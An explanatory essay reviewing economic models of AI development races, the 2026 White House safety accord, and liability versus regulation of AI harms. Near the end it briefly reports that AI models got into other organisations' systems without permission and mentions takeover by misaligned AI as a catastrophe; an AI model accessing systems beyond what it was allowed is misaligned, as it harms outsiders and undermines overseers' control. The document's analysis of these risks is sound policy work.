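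When the hazard is above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the hazard it avoids is greater than the 20 percentage points of profit growth it gives up. Racing by every developer is then no longer an equilibrium.

In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because a developer gives up less growth by waiting. If safety advanced at four fifths of racing speed in the example, the cutoffs would be 4% and 8%, so developers facing a hazard of 5% could agree to pace. But if the frontier is already so far ahead that safety would take too long to catch up, even developers that would have paced from the threshold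 keep racing.

In the short race under private harm, carelessness spread throughout a wide dilemma zone. Here, developers can sustain pacing whenever both would do better by it than by racing, although they may still end up racing. One reason is that one careful round was enough to lose the whole prize in the short race, whereas this race has no finish line. A developer that slows down keeps its business and can speed up again if its rival does.

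The September statements are consistent with developers being in the middle range, where they prefer pacing but won't go first. If that is where they are, Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity, since a developer that wanted everyone to slow down would still refuse to go first if it expected its rivals to race. But a company hoping for rules that kept out newcomers could have made the same statements, so they aren't enough to show which range the industry is in. Amodei's concession about China also points to a limit of the model, in which the leader can wait for its rival because the rival will also pace once it catches up. Amodei expects that Chinese projects would pull ahead instead.

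### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A developer can respond only to what it sees, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which developers keep a new model inside the company for a fixed time before releasing it. Until its release, the model earns nothing, adds no risk and is invisible to the rival. A developer that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that its rival cannot erase, because once the rival finds out, it can only race too.

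With the growth rates above and a hazard of 15%, pacing is possible only if the lag is at most about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 12%, where pacing is barely better than racing, the limit falls to about one year. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

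Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers races in which stopping is permanent. In its model, the danger comes from developing new technology and not from having it, so the risk ends once both developers have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot pass the point where the extra profit from going further would no longer outweigh the added danger, even against a rival that stood still. A developer can stop there knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If developers are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops falls behind while the other keeps creating danger for both. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

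Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers who each suspect that their rival is the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, an early stop is possible, but better monitoring can prevent it. Each developer then loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so both wait for the other to stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

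Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mostly reduces the danger because developers learn something different. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are just before making a single irrevocable choice, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's developers learn what their rivals are doing while they still have time to match it.

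### Racing at an expected loss

Developers may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm that achieves AGI should expect a loss instead of a gain, but the firms still race.

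Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of bringing its developer 100 and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 300. The developer's expected payoff is −20. But if a rival builds it first, the other firms face the same risk without the chance of a gain, and their expected payoff is −90. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody will, it would rather be the one that does. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

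The same critical number of firms matters for policies that restrict computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at that number. With few firms, extra resources may go partly into safety, so restrictions could backfire. In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer work, its rivals slow down as well. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up.

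*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models this pressure. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. If the loosest choice passes an unknown limit, every player loses 1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize π, and a number α, unrelated to the growth rate above, measures how decisive a small advantage is. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players loosen their restrictions to the degree chosen by the one that values the prize most.

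If the risk rises in proportion to the loosening and *N* players compete, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)]

Suppose the prize is worth 0.1, a tenth of what disaster costs:

| Players | Chance of disaster, α = 3 | Chance of disaster, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With two players and a highly decisive advantage, each accepts a 42% chance of disaster for an even chance at a prize worth a tenth of what they would lose in a disaster. Both would be far better off if they agreed to take no risk. The size of the disaster does restrain them, since the chance of disaster would fall to 7% if the prize were worth only a hundredth of the loss.

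More competitors make this race safer because a slight advantage is then less likely to decide who wins, while a player still loses the same 1 in a disaster however many others it ruins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find the opposite in a later model, where adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources and shifts more of it into speed. Anyone who wants to make AI safer by merging companies, or by keeping many of them in business, therefore needs to know which model fits the industry better.

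### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result with two states that are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π (here the chance that the AI is safe), it yields a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

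Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state deploys first when it expects a higher payoff from leading than from following. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on whether *V*, the AI's value, exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. Suppose deployment costs 10 (*I*), the AI is 80% likely to be safe (π), the follower gets nothing (*S* = 0) and each state would lose 200 in a disaster. A state will then rush to deploy an AI worth more than 12.5, although it can expect to gain from doing so only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". If the loss were 400, the region would widen, because the second value would rise to 112.5 while the first stayed at 12.5.

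In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more terrible war makes it more cautious. In Tan's race, a state that waits faces the same ruin as the one that deploys, and fear of that ruin can even make it deploy sooner. If a state believes its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, with the numbers above it would rather deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it.

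The cancellation assumes that if you do not deploy, your rival will. Take an AI worth 50, inside the suicide region. A state that deploys can expect −10 and one that follows −40, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and try to deploy first if it doesn't. This is the same coordination problem as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, and the size of the disaster matters again. If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 200, the leader could expect to gain 10 and would deploy even against a rival that held back. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two players choose before the race whether to cooperate, and restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this result but replies that the race is already under way.

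### What decides whether shared ruin restrains

| Model | When developers choose | Can a rival respond in time? | What the loser gets if there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Once | No | Anything from nothing to the full prize, depending on enmity |
| Polborn | Once | No | Nothing |
| Tan | At the moment of deployment | No | Little or nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuously | Yes, if the lag is short enough | Continuing, smaller profits |

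Today's AI companies look more like the case in the last row than the others. They release one model after another, and a company that comes second with one model still has customers. Under those conditions, the risk of a disaster that ruins them all could restrain them if the threat to their own profits were large enough and they could check on one another.

The other rows describe a last step that nobody could counter, such as a system that gave its owner a permanent lead. An industry could move from one situation to the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time for safety work. Close to AGI, the side that was behind would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose everything, and it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

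Tan proposes pairing monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 44% of the value would raise the point at which a state rushes to deploy from 12.5 to 112.5, the same point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. A penalty of 400 that fell only on a state whose AI caused the disaster would have the same effect, though Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. Sharing the prize reduces what a state gains by being first, but leaves it exposed to a disaster that its rival causes. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats these two sources of the rush separately.

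## How much of the rush comes from the prize and how much from sharing the risk?

A developer that slows down gives its rivals a better chance of winning, and its sacrifice also makes them safer. Gan models both effects together and measures how much each speeds up the race. Separating them matters because some policies act on only one. For example, a law that made developers pay for the danger they create would not change the reward for finishing first.

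### A race with three developers

Three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the "takeoff period". Each developer has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It spends 5% of that power on safety research, a fixed share of its choosing on capability research, and the rest on serving customers. If half goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens it only to about 22 months, because a slower developer reaches the later stages with more computing power.

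A catastrophic failure or loss of control at any one of the three developers destroys what all three have at stake. Part of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and it accumulates each month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. If all three developers race through the period in 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

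If the developers avoid an AI failure, each has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth 3*B*. A developer that arrives a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. The developers also prefer to be paid sooner, discounting future payoffs at 0.25% a month.

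### What a month of delay buys

An extra month gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also exposes everyone to the existing models for longer. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period. If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

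At racing speed, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 because it adds safety knowledge, and raises it by about 0.026 because it lengthens exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, or *V*, and puts it at 8.3% here. One extra month would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Each extra month of delay is worth less to developers than the last, because safety knowledge has already removed much of the hazard. They keep slowing down until another month is worth no more than what they lose by waiting, a loss Gan calls the hurdle. This depends on developers learning from safety research. If they learned nothing, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

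### Four hurdles

Suppose a common rule sets one research share for all three developers, chosen to maximise the combined value of their stakes without counting anyone else's losses. A month's delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, since all three arrive a month later. It reduces the value of their stakes only through discounting, *r*, or 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is above 0.25%.

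Suppose instead that each developer chooses alone but the prize is awarded by lottery, so moving faster doesn't improve its chance of winning. A developer still loses 0.25% by delaying a month. But if only one of the three slows down, cumulative hazard falls by only a third of *V*. All three stakes become safer by that amount, but the developer counts only the benefit to its own. It accepts the delay if *V*/3 is above 0.25%, that is, if *V* is above *Nr*, or 0.75%.

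When speed does improve the odds, a month's delay also lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of the developer's expected stake of 2*B* (its own business plus a third of the prize). In Gan's notation, this is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ (0.075) measures how strongly a month's lead affects the odds and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the developers' total possible gain. With discounting, the loss is 2.75%.

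A developer that counted all the hazard it creates, including the danger to its rivals' stakes, would have a hurdle of 2.75%. In the actual race it counts only a third of that hazard, so its hurdle is three times as high, about 8.3%.

| Situation | Hurdle | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
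| Each developer counts all the hazard it creates | *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | *Nr* | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | *r* | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Developers limited to a research share of 0.06% could still make progress, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By then, that share is larger than a developer's whole stock at the start. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the developers do. If developers could barely use new chips to build better models, investors might pay for fewer of them, and the 0.06% share would then delay AI for much longer. A milder common rule, which could delay arrival by at most a year, would allow a research share of 7.7% and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

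Adding developers raises the racing hurdle, because each one takes a smaller part of the hazard into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two developers, the hurdle is 5% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6%, research takes all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, developers may each do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. That agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although in their model newcomers split a fixed pool of resources.

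### Why the blame depends on the order

The share of the added risk that comes from the prize for speed depends on whether the prize is removed before or after developers start counting all the hazard they create. The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the prize first lowers the chance to 12%, which accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If developers first start counting all the hazard, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%.

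The order in which we remove the two forces matters because they multiply each other. With discounting alone, a month's delay loses 0.25%. The prize raises that loss elevenfold, to 2.75%, and counting only a third of the hazard then triples it. Each force adds less without the other, so whichever we remove first gets the credit for their joint effect.

Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In that run, the prize multiplied the cost of a month by only about 2.3, while sharing the risk still tripled it.

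| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, each developer counting all the hazard it creates | 33% | about 8% |
| Chance of catastrophe, no prize for speed | 12% | about 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe, common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the difference due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the prize, if removed last | 39% | 20% |
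| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the more dangerous scenario, the prize is the main reason for the rush. In the milder one, sharing the risk matters slightly more, and making developers count the danger to their rivals would do a little more good than removing the prize.

### A prize inferred from the speed

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25% is Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. None of these inputs is an estimate of how real companies behave.

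No one measured the size of the prize's effect either. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share. Discounting and shared risk explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the prize has to explain the rest. Any other reason to hurry is therefore counted as part of the prize. Real developers might also race because they distrust a rival's values, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or because they think the risk is much lower than 75%.

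Developers might rush even without a prize if they thought the risk was lower. At a full-speed risk of 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% at the assumed racing speed. That is below the 0.75% hurdle developers face with no prize, so they would put more than half their computing power into research. The same is true at any risk below about 11.8%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, as Gan notes, though these don't assume a race at full speed and so should be lower than the model's. If company leaders privately agree with the surveyed researchers, convincing them that the danger is greater could slow them more than reducing the prize would.

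The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a research share of 50% an equilibrium. A period that short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If κ keeps its original value and the period lasts 9 or 12 months, developers still race, putting everything they can into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% to 79%.

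### What full liability would leave in place

A perfect liability rule among developers would produce the 2.75% case, though Gan does not present it as a legal reform. Each developer would bear its own loss and pay for the stakes its rivals lost. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 33% without any limit on speed.

The remaining gap to the common rule's 6% comes from the prize. As in the short race under private harm, a developer owes its rivals nothing for taking away their chance of winning. The payment would also be hard to collect, because the catastrophe destroys the stake of the developer that should pay, so a charge on risky research would have to come beforehand.

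### When only one developer slows down

If one developer adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% on its own, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of this drop comes from the restrained developer no longer adding much danger itself, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not responded.

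By doing this, the developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Smaller cuts made alone achieve only a slightly larger share of what the same limit on everyone would achieve. When one developer cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if the limit applied to everyone, so acting alone achieves about 30% of the rule's effect.

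Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. Three developers respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times each business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times each business, so the case offers little support for the hope that one company's restraint will spread.

A promise by all three developers to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold either. At that pace, a further month of delay is worth 0.25%, far below the racing hurdle, so each developer would gain by breaking the promise. But developers in Gan's model choose their speed once, so they cannot respond to a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers sustain pacing without a binding rule because they can respond to cheating.

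### Compulsory safety spending

A regulator might make every developer spend more on safety without limiting speed. In the model, developers then speed up, because a safer race gives them less reason to wait. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% increases the research share from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, the research share rises to 75% and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. The same safety spending would reduce that chance to about 46% if the research share stayed at 50%, and to 4.1% under a common rule.

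Gan's model also has a weakness in the 25% case, where safety and research together take up all the computing power and leave none for customers. The developers in the model accept this because they ignore revenue during the race. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so it probably couldn't speed up as much, and compulsory spending might work better than it does in the model.

Developers in the model also can't choose their own level of safety spending. If they could, they would move all their customer-facing computing power into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. The model therefore can't predict how much safety research companies would do voluntarily.

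### Publishing every finding at once

If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which removes the prize for speed. Sharing the risk also stops distorting the decision. A developer that cuts its research alone delays everyone's arrival by a third as much as if all three had cut theirs, and lowers the hazard by a third as much. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, the hurdle is *r*, the same as under the common rule. The developers slow to a research share of 0.06% without anyone setting a limit.

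The result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately, and each would have a reason to cheat, since releasing findings late or keeping some private would give it a head start. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who could also use the findings. It also treats catastrophe as a failure of the developers' own systems, so it doesn't account for the danger that someone else might use published research to cause harm. The result is therefore more useful for explaining which incentives produce the rush than for supporting a policy of publishing everything. Publishing only safety findings, or letting inspectors see how a developer uses its computing power, would not have the same effect, because capability findings would stay private.

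### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. In it they write that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

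*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

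The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later, but it sets no penalties or speed limit and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not change who pays when a model causes harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the AI race itself, because Americans bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

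In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still chooses its own research share and faces the 8.3% hurdle. The audits could lead companies to do more safety research, but the accord requires no particular amount, and even a fivefold increase would leave the 53.6% chance of catastrophe. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they would respond by raising their research share to 61%, which would bring the chance of catastrophe to 66%.

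Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. His old team negotiated binding national security agreements with companies, and he says a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. He also argues that a company will move money from capabilities to safety only if extra safety work is at least as profitable as extra capability work.

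Gan's conclusion that the accord leaves speed unchanged follows almost directly from how the model works. Developers in it slow down only by choosing a smaller research share, and the accord doesn't mention research shares. In practice, an auditor might find a serious fault, and a board might hold back an AI model until engineers had fixed it. If that happened at every company, the audits would act like a weak common rule. But a company that delayed alone would lose ground to the rest, which gives its board a reason not to wait for the fix.

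The model also can't measure some of the good that audits might do, because Gan counts only catastrophes that destroy the developers' stakes. Mascellino reports that, before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar testing incidents. An audit that prevented such break-ins would spare outsiders a loss that the model leaves out.

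Writing the four layers into law would make them compulsory but still let each company set its own pace. A common rule on research would go further, but companies that agreed on one privately could be accused of breaking antitrust law. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together on safety. Martin thinks companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would not act against them, but the standards they have agreed to discuss concern safety controls, not speed.

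## What changes when people outside the industry suffer the harm?

Even a binding agreement on speed could leave the public in more danger than it would choose. Gan's common rule for three developers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but it is based only on the developers' own stakes. It leaves out everyone else's losses and what customers gain from AI beyond the price they pay, so Gan does not treat it as the best outcome for society.

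Suppose outsiders would lose as much in a catastrophe as the three developers combined. A month of delay would then protect about twice as much value, while the developers would still lose the same amount by waiting. A rule that counted both groups' losses would keep slowing the race until another month cut cumulative hazard by only about half of the 0.25% at which the developers would stop slowing down. If outsiders stood to lose a hundred times as much as the developers, the reduction needed to justify another month would be close to zero.

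Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would also always race under a narrower range of conditions if they counted some of society's losses. In the earlier example with a hazard of 5% a year, racing was worth 6.7 years of current profit to each developer and pacing 5. At that hazard and a 30% discount rate, the risk of a disaster lowers the value of racing by about a seventh of what the developer would have to pay when the disaster came. Both developers would therefore prefer pacing if each had to count an outside loss of more than about 12 years of its current profit.

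### Adding outsiders to the short race

The case against regulating low-risk races also changes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a setback could affect society as a whole, but their extension spreads the loss only to the rival developer. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, adds outsiders to their short race and still counts everything per round, as they do.

Two careful developers earn 50 each per round, and two careless ones earn 75(1 − *p*) each. Suppose that each careless developer's disaster, which happens with probability *p*, also costs outsiders *l* times what a careful developer earns. Care is then better for developers and outsiders together when 50 exceeds 75(1 − *p*) − 50*lp*. For any speed *s*, the condition is:

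*p* > (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *l*)

At a setback risk of 0.2, a safety rule leaves each developer 10 worse off. If *l* is 1, the rule spares outsiders an expected loss of 10 per developer, so the two cancel out. If *l* is 10, it spares them an expected loss of 100 per developer.

| Outsiders' loss per disaster, as a multiple of a careful developer's earnings | Care is better for everyone together above | Care spreads if developers pay nothing to outsiders, above | Care spreads if developers pay outsiders in full, above |
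|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

When outsiders suffer the harm, the zone in which a safety rule was expected to backfire shrinks from a third of the range of risks to almost nothing. Developers who don't compensate outsiders behave exactly as before, so the dilemma zone expands to fill the space.

Making developers pay in full for harm to outsiders narrows the dilemma zone but doesn't close it, because a careless developer can still take the prize from a careful rival without compensating that rival. It is also optimistic to assume that a developer can pay in full, since it loses everything it earned in the race when its AI fails.

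For long races, Han and colleagues recommended encouraging risk-taking when the setback risk was between 0.25 and 0.5. If each disaster does outsiders harm worth at least twice a careful developer's income, taking care is better for developers and outsiders combined throughout that range, and the argument for encouraging risk no longer holds.

### Lawsuits or safety standards?

Unlike a customer, an outsider cannot demand a lower price for a risky product. Outsiders depend on a court to make the developer pay for harm or on a regulator to require precautions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares these two approaches.

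In Shavell's model, companies spend money on care to make accidents less likely. The harm an accident would do varies by company. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the distribution, so it must set one standard for all. Liability lets each company fit its care to its own risk, but a company ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for and discounts the rest by its chance of escaping a lawsuit.

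Suppose that spending 2 million dollars on care leaves a 2% chance of an accident, spending 4 million leaves 1%, and so on in proportion. Half the companies could cause 100 million dollars of harm and half could cause 900 million. The first group should spend 2 and the second 6, which brings the average cost per company, including expected harm, to 8. The best single standard is about 4.5, too strict for the first group and too lax for the second. These are the average costs when every company can afford to pay:

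| Accidents that lead to a successful lawsuit | Liability alone | One standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Half | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| A quarter | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

When half of accidents lead to a lawsuit, the best combination has a standard of only 2. That standard stops the less dangerous companies from doing too little, while the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous ones spend 4.2. When only a quarter of accidents lead to a lawsuit, liability is too weak to add anything, and the regulator must return to the stricter standard. Shavell proves that this pattern holds in general. Liability alone is best if companies always pay in full, regulation alone is enough if they rarely do, and a combination is best in between.

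In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. When advanced AI harms outsiders, developers can pay only so much and might escape a lawsuit, which favours regulation. Knowledge favours liability, as long as developers understand their own models better than a regulator does. But Shavell also considers a case in which companies underestimate a danger that the regulator knows more about. Liability then works even less well, because companies take only as much care as they think the risk warrants.

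### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds a model around this disagreement. In the model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users, then release it widely or withdraw it. Each additional user slightly harms the whole population, for example by worsening fraud or political polarisation.

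Suppose there are 99 households, and the developer suffers as much harm as any one of them. The system is worth 10 to each user, who pays the full 10 for it. Each user is expected to cause 0.5 of harm to every household and to the developer, so an extra user brings a benefit of 10 and a total expected harm of 50. The developer counts only its own 0.5, so it releases the system to everyone at once. It doesn't test first, because no plausible result would change its decision.

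If the developer had to compensate the households, it would count the full 50 and hold the system back. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this rule leads to the right amount of testing and the right release decision, provided the developer and society agree about the risk. But if the developer thinks the harm is 0.05 instead of 0.5, it expects to bear only 5 per user, compensation included, and releases the system anyway. A court could later make it pay in full, but only after the harm had occurred.

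Experts often disagree in this way. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide instead. The regulator would first allow full release or cap the number of users in a test, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because even the most cautious developer in the model would want at least as many test users as the cap allows. The policy also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

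Taxes do worse in the model only before the test, when a single tax per user cannot make developers with different beliefs all choose the right number of test users. After the test, the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a harmful system, so no developer will release it. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of test users would work before the test, but it would in effect be a cap.

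In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. The new result depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a developer's optimism always counts as a mistake. If the regulator is wrong, the policy enforces the regulator's error. The result also requires a test that reveals the harm and a release that the regulator can reverse. If neither party can undo a release, the regulator has to use what it knows at the start to decide whether to allow it.

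Some developers test without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks. In their model, a developer with a saleable product does this only if it bears enough of the external harm itself. A real company might do so because it fears lawsuits or reputational damage, or cares about the people affected.

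### How fast should AI spread?

Releasing an AI system affects how many people use it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when companies ignore part of the damage it might do.

In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back and suffer annual damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best approach is therefore to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as a disaster becomes less likely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year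 and the old one by 2%.

If a technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, because the damage grows with its capabilities. Waiting also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. These reasons justify slower adoption only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

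Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the companies' choice by assuming that they count only the square root of the damage. A sector that could do damage worth four times its output therefore counts only twice its output. Their formula then gives these levels of adoption after 30 years without a disaster:

| Yearly improvement in the new technology | Sectors that should be using it | Sectors that would be using it |
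|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 29% | 92% |
| 3.8% | 14% | 37% |

A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that each sector ignores. For the sector above, with 2.6% annual improvement, the tax would start at 71% of its output and fall to 19% after 30 years without a disaster.

A regulator would need to know a great deal about each sector to set a separate tax for each one. A uniform tax is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. For example, AI-generated disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they would be among the first to adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date and letting the rest choose.

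The 40-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured the probability or the damage. The result also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. The economist Gans (2024), not to be confused with Gan, assumes instead that people learn about AI's harms by using it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of his result, learning through use can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

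### Benefits reach outsiders too

Outsiders can gain from AI as well as be harmed by it, for example if a company uses AI to discover a treatment and competitors later sell it cheaply. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit will release too little AI.
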